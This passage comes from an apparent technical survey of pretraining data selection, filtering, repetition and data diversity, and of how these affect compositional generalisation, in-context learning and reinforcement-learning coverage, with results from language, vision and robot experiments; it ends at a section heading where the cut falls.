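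They tested the idea on SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus with seven domains, using models with 160 million parameters. The table compares equal shares for every domain with RegMix, DoGE and three other methods of setting the mixture. It gives perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better. In the second column of results, the target was Common Crawl text and the models trained on the other six domains. In the third, only 300 million tokens were available, so training repeated the smaller domains many times.

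| Mixture | Training data matches target (Δ = 0.08) | Target missing from training data (Δ = 0.47) | Scarce data (Δ = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 19.71 | 49.19 | 28.60 |
| RegMix | 19.80 | 40.63 | 28.24 |
| DoGE | 20.17 | 40.67 | 27.62 |
| Skill-It | 19.68 | 41.08 | 27.38 |
| Aioli | 19.77 | 40.17 | 27.11 |
| TANDEM | 19.66 | 40.24 | 26.02 |

When the data matched the target, no method clearly beat equal shares. RegMix led by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead disappeared. When the target was missing or data was scarce, every method beat equal shares. For models with 1.1 billion parameters, TANDEM's advantage was 0.11 points with matched data, 5.31 with the target missing and 2.29 with scarce data.

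However, the runs were short. The paper's settings imply about 655 million training tokens, or four per parameter for the smaller models and fewer than one for the larger. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so some of the gains that Wang and colleagues count as advancement might fade with more training.

The same pattern appeared in the selection of individual texts. A model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained further on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, or on a selected 60% of them. When the target was more pages of the same kind, the best selection method averaged 17.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 17.2% for using everything. When the target was worked solutions to mathematical problems, the same method averaged 31.3%. Methods that did not use the target scored below 15%, worse than random selection.

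### When filtering forces repetition

The scarce-data column shows that repetition can itself create a gap, because the model becomes better at predicting the text it has memorised than new text of the same kind. A strict filter makes this more likely because it leaves less text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now prefer because they need less compute per token.

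One study fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were different. Dense models with 80 million parameters became slightly worse at about eight passes over the data, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters became worse from about four. The mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense ones when trained on new text, but worse at 32 passes. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those that are idle for any given token, so a developer who counts only active parameters may underestimate how much new text a mixture-of-experts model needs.

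A likely reason is that each expert sees only part of the data. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, settles early in training, so each expert trains repeatedly on the same small portion. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the damage considerably. With strong dropout, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 passes over the data, although no method made repeated text as good as new text.

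Jha and colleagues also compared filtering and repetition in models with 80 million active parameters. At the same number of passes, DCLM's filtered text always gave better results than its unfiltered pool. But the filter keeps only about one token in 40, so they also compared one pass over unfiltered text with 32 passes over filtered text, and the unfiltered text gave better results. They expect moderate filtering with moderate repetition to beat both, and cite an earlier finding that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat a single pass over a collection ten times as large.

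*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on data in which a tenth of the tokens were repeats, warns that people might use its findings to justify harsher filters. Such filters could remove useful text in smaller languages or on minority subjects merely because it looks repetitive.

### When a small selection wins

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) works out when training on a selected part of a dataset can beat training on all of it. It studies a linear classifier whose training labels come from a source that may be unreliable, and compares small and large datasets with good and poor labels. Using all the data is best in three of the four cases. The exception is a large dataset with good labels, where keeping only the hard examples is better. If the labels are poor and the developer has to discard some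 data, a reliable selector should keep the easy examples.

Studies using AIME, a mathematics competition, have produced conflicting results. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.7% after further training on 1,000 carefully selected solutions, compared with 50.2% after training on 114,000 less carefully selected ones. But another study found that on the hardest questions, 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a million gave 64.9%. One proposed explanation is that the model could already solve most ordinary problems and only needed refining, but still had to learn how to solve the hardest ones.

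Pretraining is closer to the second situation, because the model starts with no knowledge and the supply of good text may run short. Even the one case that favours a small selection may depend on the loss function. Dohmatob and colleagues trained their classifier with squared error, whereas Wang and colleagues used a classification loss and found that when the full dataset matched the target, no selection beat it.

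### How compute, repetition and the gap fit together

A raw crawl is a poor match for almost anything a developer wants a model to do, so by Wang and colleagues' reasoning, filtering should be able to raise the ceiling. It did not do so in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, although their test text was also cleaner than their training text. The two studies mean different things by the ceiling. Wang's team assumes unlimited data and a model of fixed size. Such a model must always compromise between kinds of text, so the share of each kind in the training data always matters. Mohri's team fixes the amount of data and lets the model grow. A large enough model can learn every kind of text separately, provided the context shows which kind it is reading. Correcting the shares then helps little, while discarding text removes whatever the model could have learned from it.

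Real training runs lie between these extremes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents BETR, a method developed at Apple that ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers compared several cut-offs on Nemotron-CC. Keeping the top 3% of tokens was best at 10²⁰ FLOPs and keeping the top 30% was best at 10²³. The best percentage roughly followed

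$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \, C^{0.25},$$

where C is the compute in FLOPs. None of these runs repeated any text, so avoiding repetition cannot be the only reason larger models prefer looser filters. When the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best cut-off loosened much more slowly, which points to capacity as the main reason.

The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, far below the 10³⁰ that Mohri's team projects. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Nemotron-CC has already been cleaned and includes rewritten text. The BETR researchers also warn that their formula may not hold near 100%. Still, a developer who starts from a reasonably clean corpus may have reason to stop filtering at a much smaller compute budget than one who starts from a raw crawl.

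At ordinary compute budgets, data selection greatly reduces the compute needed for training. Models trained on the top 10% of data as ranked by BETR used about a fifth of the compute to match models trained on all the data. But selecting data for some benchmarks can weaken performance on others. A model trained on data selected to resemble ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten, but averaged 44.2% on 39 others, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on data selected by DCLM's filter.

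### Looser filters in practice

Poolside loosened its data filters between two mixture-of-experts coding models. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), each model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens. For the first, Laguna M.1, Poolside filtered web data strictly and set the data mixture by hand, and training ended up repeating the best parts of the corpus too often.

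For Laguna XS.2, Poolside removed a page only when confident it was pure noise. This excluded 25.8% of the web samples and recovered about 34% of the high-quality documents that the old rules and classifiers had thrown away. The company scored the remaining pages on qualities such as information density, educational value and commercial bias. It then grouped them by score and sampled less often from the lower groups, keeping some mediocre pages to retain rare subjects and styles.

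The final models cannot show how much the looser filter helped, because XS.2 is much smaller than M.1, with 3 billion active parameters instead of 23.4 billion, and Poolside also added synthetic text and an automatic method of setting the mixture. Poolside's approach offers an alternative to the filters Mohri and colleagues tested, which either kept or discarded each document. A developer can keep nearly everything and train more often on the better pages. The experiments by Mohri and colleagues do not establish whether that would beat an unweighted crawl at very high compute.

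## Why variety in the data decides what a model can generalise to

Poolside kept mediocre pages for their rare subjects. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a model gains from variety rather than quantity. Much of the evidence concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that each appeared in the training data. For example, a model trained on examples of Thai dishes and steamed dishes may or may not be able to handle a steamed Thai dish.

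### A grid of combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated variety from quantity by arranging pictures on a grid. Each picture has two labelled factors, such as colour and shape, and each factor has n possible values, which makes n² combinations. In training, every value appears in k combinations. The test uses all the others. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

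| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test | test |
| Blue | test | training | training | test |
| Green | test | test | training | training |
| Yellow | training | test | test | training |

Every colour and every shape appears in training, but only eight of the sixteen combinations do. The pictures also vary in position and rotation, which are not labelled. With 8 positions and 12 rotations, the eight training combinations give 768 different pictures. The researchers could therefore add pictures without adding combinations, or add combinations while keeping the number of pictures the same.

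They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to name both values in each picture. With three values per factor and k = 2, it was almost always right on combinations from training. On new combinations, it tended to get one factor right and the other wrong. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, accuracy on the digit fell by about 78%. A likely reason is that the network used the easy factor to predict the hard one. If every red digit in training was a 1 or a 2, the network learns that red rules out a 3 and will misread a red 3 in testing.

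### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of quantity by quadrupling the training set while using three values per factor and k = 1. The set grew from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures on two datasets and up to 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on combinations seen in training.

This was the hardest possible case for extra data to help with, because with k = 1 every red object is a circle and every circle is red. However many such pictures there are, they can't show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. But extra pictures also failed to help with k = 2, in a check on photographs of real objects.

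Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training pictures, accuracy rose from 66.0% when training covered 40% of the grid to 95.1% when it covered 80%. Adding more values to each factor also helped, even with k fixed. The team picked the best version of each network by its score on the test itself, which inflates the reported accuracy, so the true accuracy is probably lower.

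*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each model trained on about 15,000 small pictures of coloured shapes. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the models drew about 40% of new combinations correctly. With four colours per shape they drew 59% to 100% correctly, and with six or more, all of them.

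The number of partners each value has in training therefore seems to matter more than the percentage of the grid that training covers. Training on a quarter of the grid pairs each shape with two colours if there are eight colours, but with four if there are sixteen. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. Robots learned a third of the possible commands, each made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. They succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had not learned when there were 180 possible commands, but on only 29% when there were 48. The larger vocabulary also meant more commands in training (60 instead of 16), so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

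Sethi and colleagues found that generalisation was poor for one pair of factors, shape and the number of objects. Even when the training data covered 75% of the possible combinations, accuracy was only 10% on shape and 46% on number. In most of these pictures, the objects touched and merged into one.

Variety also did little for values outside the range of the training data. Models trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw one with a radius of 24 pixels, but failed at 27 pixels and above. Raising the number of pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 made no clear difference. When models were asked for a position outside the training range, they made mistakes on other factors as well. Their accuracy on size fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, even though they had been trained on those sizes. Dataset designers should therefore make each factor's range at least as wide as the range needed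 in use. It is not yet known whether the same limits hold for large image generators and natural photographs.

### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues also looked at what the extra combinations changed inside the network. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, from which a final layer predicts the colour and shape. When training covered less than about 10% of the grid, the representation did not reliably separate the values. Between about 25% and 75%, it contained all the information needed, yet accuracy on new combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, the representation became nearly additive, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets.

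In an additive representation, the list for a red triangle is the sum of one list for red and another for triangle:

$$f(\text{red triangle}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}}.$$

Researchers call this linear factorisation. It follows that

$$f(\text{red triangle}) = f(\text{red square}) - f(\text{blue square}) + f(\text{blue triangle}),$$

and all three combinations on the right are in the training half of the table above. One can thus calculate the representation of a red triangle without a picture of one. Uselis and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to get every other combination right. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that means 200 combinations out of 10,000.

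The proof has demanding assumptions. The sums must be exact, every combination in training must have the same number of pictures, and the lists for different values must be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more values than the representation has dimensions. The training combinations must also form a connected chain, as they do in the table. If red and blue appeared only as circles and squares, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars, each value would still appear in two combinations, but no combination would connect the two groups, so the red triangle would remain undetermined.

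The proof also does not show how to obtain an additive representation, which required more than three quarters of the grid in the experiments. Two combinations per value are enough only if a model already has this structure, so it matters whether large pretrained models do.

Pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues took representations from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without captions, and estimated the list of numbers for each value from two combinations. Accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% for some factors. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, but neither was accurate on every factor. Training a small classifier on more combinations still helped. On a set of invented shapes, increasing its training data from 25% of the combinations to 93% raised accuracy from 70% to 95% with DINOv2 and from 64% to 84%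 with CLIP.

Gaps in the pretraining data may be one reason the structure is incomplete. In a grid of nouns and adjectives from the captions of LAION-400M, a scraped set of 400 million captioned pictures, most cells were empty. Pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. Captions make the gaps look larger than they are, since people seldom write that a seat is tiny. Some pairs, such as "liquid seat", also describe things that hardly exist. But a larger scrape would not fill the grid, because each added factor multiplies the number of cells.

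In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that a model needs an additive representation to generalise to new combinations, if its final classifier is linear and meets three conditions. The classifier must be able to predict every combination, classify all of them correctly after training on any permitted subset, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset it was trained on.

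For factors with two values each, they prove that the representation must then be additive and that the directions for different factors must be orthogonal (at right angles), so a change of colour does not shift the scores for shape. The proof covers training subsets that contain either just over half of all combinations, or a single starting combination plus one variation of it for each factor. With ten factors, these subsets hold 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

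The third condition is an idealisation, because classifiers trained on different data rarely agree exactly. Still, the team found partly additive, nearly orthogonal representations in CLIP, DINO and a similar model, SigLIP. The stronger this structure was, the better the model did on new combinations.

### Combining words and steps of reasoning

Earlier studies found that transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, cope better with new words in familiar grammatical structures than with new structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute this to the datasets, which contained many different words but few different structures. When they varied the number of different words and structures, greater variety was associated with better generalisation, equally for both. The quantity of data also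 has some value. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of turning questions into database queries, reports that more training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, though these combinations remained a challenge at every dataset size.

Many questions also require a combination of steps. To say where the composer of a film was born, one must first identify the composer and then find the birthplace. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied this with random tables in place of real facts, so that a model could not fall back on other regularities. An input consists of three symbols. One table turns the first two into a hidden intermediate result, and another turns that result and the third symbol into the answer:

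$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3).$$

Suppose the composer of film A also directed film B. A model that sees only questions and final answers could learn this if questions about "the composer of film A" and "the director of film B" had the same answers, such as the same birthplace and birth year. It could then swap one phrase for the other in a new question, say about the person's school. Chang and colleagues define a dataset's coverage as all the inputs that such swaps can reach from its examples. This is broader than the share of possible combinations that appears in training, because it includes unseen combinations that swaps can reach.

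With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, GPT-2-style models never did better than chance on inputs outside the coverage, however long they trained. They learned inputs inside the coverage sooner when more shared questions supported the necessary swap, and one shared question was often not enough. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar steps jumped to nearly 100% at around 20,000 examples, about a third of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations.

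The team proved how quickly this requirement grows. If a model needs m shared questions to trust a swap, the number of examples N grows with the number of symbols n as

$$N \propto n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/m},$$

apart from slowly growing factors. They measured an exponent of 2.26, close to the 2.25 that m = 2 predicts. Doubling the number of symbols therefore requires about 4.8 times as many examples. The exponent was essentially the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model did not slow this growth.

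Writing out the intermediate results slowed the growth in the number of training examples needed as the number of symbols increased. For a task with three steps, the growth exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols takes 3.4 times as many examples instead of 6. A task is harder when one symbol affects the answer by two routes, because two inputs with the same intermediate result may then need different answers. Even with 50,000 training examples, models did not fully learn such a task in a normal run, and one reached 96% after 36,000 epochs. Writing out the intermediate results helped but did not remove the problem.

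These results show a limit on one way of generalising. Real language allows others, because the same fact can be used in the first step of one question and the second step of another, whereas the two random tables had nothing in common.

### Combinations that only look new

A test can also make generalisation look better than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or picking the most frequent one. Those two functions give the same result in either order, so if "sort, then pick" is in the training data, "pick, then sort" is a new sequence for a task the model has already been trained on.

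The researchers grouped sequences that gave the same results and varied how many groups appeared in both training and test. Small models trained only on final results scored close to zero on new sequences when training and test shared no groups, and 70% to 80% when they shared all of them. Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the task, showed the same pattern.

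Models that learned to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length. They did worse when a function appeared in positions where it had seldom appeared in training, so writing out the steps does not replace variety in the data. A developer would need to vary where each function occurs as well as which functions occur together.

Pruthi and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of real programs. Training on other programs that did the same job raised its accuracy considerably, while training on programs that did different jobs hardly helped. Real programs differ in too many ways for this result to prove that doing the same job was the cause. But it suggests that a randomly chosen test set can overstate how well a model handles new combinations, because many test items will have an equivalent in the training data.

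### How many tasks a model must see

The variety of tasks in the data matters, as well as the variety of content within each task. A large language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given three English words with their Welsh translations and then a fourth English word, it will translate the fourth. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, investigated how many tasks a transformer must be pretrained on before it can learn a new one from examples in its prompt.

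Each of their tasks was a hidden list w of eight numbers. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, and each example paired eight random inputs x with the result

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

The team drew M tasks at random and pretrained a model on about 128 million prompts that used only those tasks. The model had to predict each result in a prompt from the examples before it. The team then tested it on new tasks.

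They compared the model with two statistical methods. The first assumes that the M pretraining tasks are the only ones in existence. It averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i w^{(i)}, \qquad a_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, set at 0.25. The second method, ridge regression, allows any task and estimates it directly from the examples:

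$$\hat{w} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y,$$

where X holds the inputs of all the examples and y their results.

Suppose each input is a single number and pretraining contained two tasks, multiplying by 2 and multiplying by 5. A prompt then pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 6 and 3 with 9. For an input of 4, the first method predicts 8, because multiplying by 2 is the closest pretraining task. Ridge regression predicts about 11.8, close to the correct 12.

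With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, excellent on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Adding more prompts about the same tasks made the model worse at new tasks below this threshold and better at them above it.

Past the threshold, the model learns a general solution, even though the more specialised first method gives the lowest possible pretraining loss on either side of it. The threshold about doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, so it grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. For a smaller model, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because a small model can memorise fewer of them.

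### How different the tasks must be

A thousand tasks can still be very similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of tasks and how much they differed. Each task was a hidden list of ten numbers, treated as an arrow of length one, so it can be pictured as a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Training tasks came from within a chosen angle of one fixed point. If that point were the North Pole of a globe, an angle of 90° would cover the northern hemisphere, and 120° would cover everything north of latitude 30° south. Each prompt contained up to 50 examples.

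When the training tasks extended less than about 120° from the pole, models handled new tasks from the same region but did badly outside it. When the training tasks extended further, models performed equally well everywhere, even close to the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135°.

A 120° region is large, covering three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one. The result is still informative because the missing tasks are the ones least like those in training, and because the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions.

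The team then trained 480 models, using between 4 and 2,048 tasks and twelve different angles. Models trained on few tasks failed on anything new, while those trained on many similar tasks could also do new tasks of the same sort. Models handled the entire sphere only when they were trained on many varied tasks. Wider regions also required more tasks, so a developer who broadens a dataset without enlarging it may get a model that does badly even on tasks similar to those it trained on.

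Past the threshold, a model generalises within one family of tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers largely failed when new tasks followed a different kind of rule or were orthogonal to every training task.

The numbers do not carry over to language. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, let alone count them, and no one can measure the angle between translating and summarising. The warning about quantity may still apply, since adding more text that exercises the same few tasks could make a model more specialised.

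### Why pretraining limits later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never produces, so the process depends on how much probability the pretrained model already gives to good answers.

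Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, call this property coverage as well, though it belongs to the model and not to the data. They study it mainly through a simpler procedure called best-of-N, in which the model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best. If each attempt has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With 100 attempts, a p of 1% gives a 63% chance of success, and a p of 0.01% gives only 1%.

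Their formal measure compares the probability π(y|x) that an answer y to a question x has in the data with the probability π̂(y|x) that the model gives it:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat{\pi}(y|x)} \ge N\right].$$

One measure of coverage is the share of answers in the data that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data does, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. The theory for reinforcement learning is less complete, but researchers generally think reinforcement learning also needs some form of coverage.

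Loss can be a poor guide to coverage, because loss is an average and coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose model A gives every answer a quarter of its probability in the data. Its loss is 2 bits per answer above the minimum, but no answer is 8 or more times too unlikely. Model B matches the data exactly on 90% of answers and makes the other 10% about a thousand times too unlikely. Its loss is only 1 bit above the minimum, yet even a hundred attempts will rarely produce an answer from that 10%. In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, Chen and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse while loss kept falling, and that coverage predicted success better when N was large. They suggest choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament designed to favour good coverage, rather than by lowest loss.

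Their argument depends on the pretraining data containing good answers. Suppose that 10% of the data's answers to a type of question are correct, and that the model gives 1% of all the data's answers a probability at least N/10 times too low. Best-of-N may then fail about 10% of the time. If the data has no correct answers of that type, the guarantee no longer holds. A model might still produce one by recombining things it has learned, but the results on the grids and the two-step tasks suggest that this works best where the corpus already contains many related combinations. Where it contains few, reinforcement learning may have almost no correct answers to reward, and the developer would have to add the missing examples first.

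## Choosing which combinations to collect

The argument for deliberately choosing which missing examples to add to a corpus rests on three claims: people will ask for combinations that the web rarely contains, more data of the same kind does not supply them, and training on a well-chosen subset of combinations can teach a model to handle the others.

### The argument for design

Image generators often fail at simple requests for details that captions seldom mention. Sethi and colleagues asked eight pretrained text-to-image models for objects of a given size, position, angle or number. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. The team did not control the models' training data, so gaps in that data are only one possible cause.

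Scraping more of the web reaches rarer combinations, but slowly. If one caption in 10 million contains a combination, collecting 1,000 examples takes 10 billion captions, and nearly all of them repeat pairings the model has already learned. In the coloured-shape experiments by Sethi and colleagues, spreading a fixed number of pictures over more combinations improved accuracy on new combinations, while adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently help.

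Whether a subset is enough depends on which combinations it includes. A designer can choose one in five steps: name the factors and their possible values, decide which factors affect one another, pick combinations that cover those interactions, divide the budget among the chosen combinations, and test the model on combinations it has not trained on.

### Naming the factors

Nobody can predict everything that people will ask of a general model, and selecting text for a guessed target can make the model worse at other tasks, as the results with BETR showed. *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing 1.5% of the 590 million files in SlimPajama. With methods that favoured files resembling books and Wikipedia, models did better at reading comprehension but badly on everyday knowledge of the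 physical world.

Their own method, DiSF, has no target. It converts each file into a list of d numbers, called features, and picks files whose features vary as independently of one another as possible. The covariance matrix C records how the features vary together, and its eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> measure how much the files vary in each independent direction. With features scaled so that the eigenvalues average 1,

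$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\lambda_i - 1)^2 = \|C\|_F^2 - d,$$

where ‖C‖<sub>F</sub><sup>2</sup> is the sum of the squared entries of C. Choosing files that keep this sum small therefore spreads the variation evenly. With two features, an even spread has eigenvalues of 1 and 1 and a sum of 2. A long, narrow spread with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2 has a sum of 3.28.

With 50 billion tokens of training, the 9 billion tokens that DiSF selected gave better average results than the full corpus. The advantage might not hold for larger models or longer runs, because the largest model tested had 1.1 billion parameters and a longer run would repeat the selected text many more times. Still, the result suggests that a developer who does not know the target in advance should aim for an even spread of text.

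An incomplete list of factors is harder to deal with, because the designer may never notice the omission. *Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, describes a case where the missing factor was language. Developers judged filters for captioned pictures mainly on English-centred benchmarks, so the filters came to favour English captions and discard others. Nguyen translated the non-English captions into English and put them through the same kind of filter. Models trained on the resulting data did better on pictures from around the world and also on ImageNet. Performance generally fell when machine-written captions replaced the translated ones for the same pictures, so the gain did not come from the pictures alone. Nguyen argues that developers should choose diversity deliberately rather than leave it as a by-product of filtering.

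Some factors also fail to combine. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) describes a robot that trained with shadows falling in some directions and could handle new directions that combined familiar horizontal and vertical components. The same approach was unreliable for a lamp's position and direction, probably because what a lamp lights up depends on both together. The paper recommends testing whether factors combine before settling on a list of them. This test can expose badly chosen factors on the list but not factors missing from it.

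### How few combinations can cover every pair

Ten factors with ten values each make 10 billion combinations, which is too many to collect. But if most interactions involve only two factors at a time, the training data needs to contain every pair of values rather than every full combination. Statisticians have long used this idea to plan experiments, and software engineers use it to test programs with many settings.

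Suppose a robot must put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. The table shows a selection of 16, and each cell gives the button to press for that object and container.

| | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 | Container 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 |
| Object 2 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 | Button 1 |
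| Object 3 | Button 3 | Button 4 | Button 1 | Button 2 |
| Object 4 | Button 4 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |

Every object appears with every container once. Each row contains all four buttons, so every object also appears with every button once. Each column contains all four buttons too, so every container appears with every button once. Such a set is an orthogonal array of strength 2, in which every pair of values from different factors appears equally often. A covering array only requires every pair to appear at least once, which is more practical when factors have different numbers of values.

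*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an orthogonal array to choose training versions of an AI agent's harness, the software around the model. For M factors with L values each, the number of combinations N in the array must satisfy

$$N = \lambda L^2, \qquad N \ge 1 + M(L-1),$$

where λ is now the number of times each pair appears. With four values per factor and each pair appearing once, N is 16 and the second condition allows up to five factors. Sixteen combinations can therefore cover every pair among five factors, although those factors make 1,024 combinations.

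The recipe corpus has 20 cuisines, 30 main ingredients, 10 cooking methods and 5 diets. Covering every pair takes at least 20 × 30 = 600 recipes, and 600 are enough. Leaving out impossible pairs such as vegan beef may add a few recipes, because each recipe removed also contained possible pairs that other recipes then have to cover. If interactions among three factors matter, the minimum rises to 20 × 30 × 10 = 6,000 recipes.

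With only two factors, every pair of values is a full combination, so covering all pairs means collecting the whole grid. A model trained on only part of the grid has to combine values itself, which worked in the grid experiments of Uselis and colleagues only to the extent that the model had an additive representation. Arrays start to save work with three factors, and they save more with each added factor. To allow for combinations that nobody can collect, Uselis and colleagues specify in advance which training subsets are possible.

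### A robot trained on a quarter of its tasks

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the 64 tasks with objects, containers and buttons. A motion-planning program produced demonstrations in a simulator, and a neural network learned to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The team kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many tasks those demonstrations covered. Even the smallest training sets included every object, container and button.

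In one comparison, a network trained on four tasks succeeded in 0.8% of its attempts at new ones. The rate rose to 23.9% with eight training tasks and 82.3% with 16. The loss on new demonstrations fell from 0.034 to 0.008, but the loss on the training tasks stayed at about 0.007, so checking only the training tasks would not have revealed the difference between the three networks.

The pairs explain much of the pattern. Each new task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. Among networks trained on the same number of tasks, success was generally higher on new tasks when more of these pairs were familiar, especially with 12 or fewer training tasks.

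An orthogonal array of 16 tasks includes every pair of factor values. Networks trained on such an array succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks, while networks trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. The second figure shows performance with full coverage rather than generalisation, because those networks had trained on every task.

Performance also levelled off at around 16 tasks when the team drew the training tasks at random, so these results are stronger evidence for covering about a quarter of the tasks than for using this exact array. The array's advantage was clearer when data was scarce. When the team gave 16 or 32 further demonstrations to networks that had trained on four or six tasks, demonstrations from the array led to more success on new tasks than those from random sets.

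A test with human demonstrations was less informative. Networks trained on an array of nine of the 27 possible tasks succeeded in 11.7% of attempts at those tasks and 13.0% of attempts at new ones. The two rates are similar, but the robot failed so often that comparing them means little.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Covering more tasks leaves fewer demonstrations for each. A budget of 640 demonstrations provides ten for each of 64 tasks or 40 for each of 16. Wang and colleagues found that the array outperformed the full set at low and medium budgets, and that the difference shrank as the budget grew. Once the data covered every pair, more demonstrations of the same tasks helped more than extra tasks.

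This need not contradict the result for coloured shapes, where spreading a fixed number of pictures over more combinations always helped. Those pictures had only two factors, so each new combination was also a new pair, but the robot's 48 tasks outside the array contained no new pairs.

Adding a few varied demonstrations to a narrow dataset can also improve performance substantially. The team trained a network on only four tasks: object 1 with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. It did those tasks well but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. The team then gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks and trained it for 5,000 more steps, after 100,000 in the first stage. Success on the 60 tasks rose to 54.7%. A network trained from scratch with the same total budget did much worse.

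This is probably because the first network could already grasp, place and press but had not learned which part of the instruction controlled which movement. In its data, object 1 always went into container 1, so the network could ignore two thirds of the instruction. By the time of the 54.7% result, the network had trained on one demonstration of each task, so the result does not measure performance on unseen tasks. Further training on the 16-task array showed a similar trend.

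The extra training lowered success on the original four tasks. It could also harm a network that had already trained on the array, perhaps because the network overfitted to 64 single demonstrations. Data that covers many combinations with few demonstrations of each therefore seems most useful for correcting a narrow dataset.

### When the factors depend on each other

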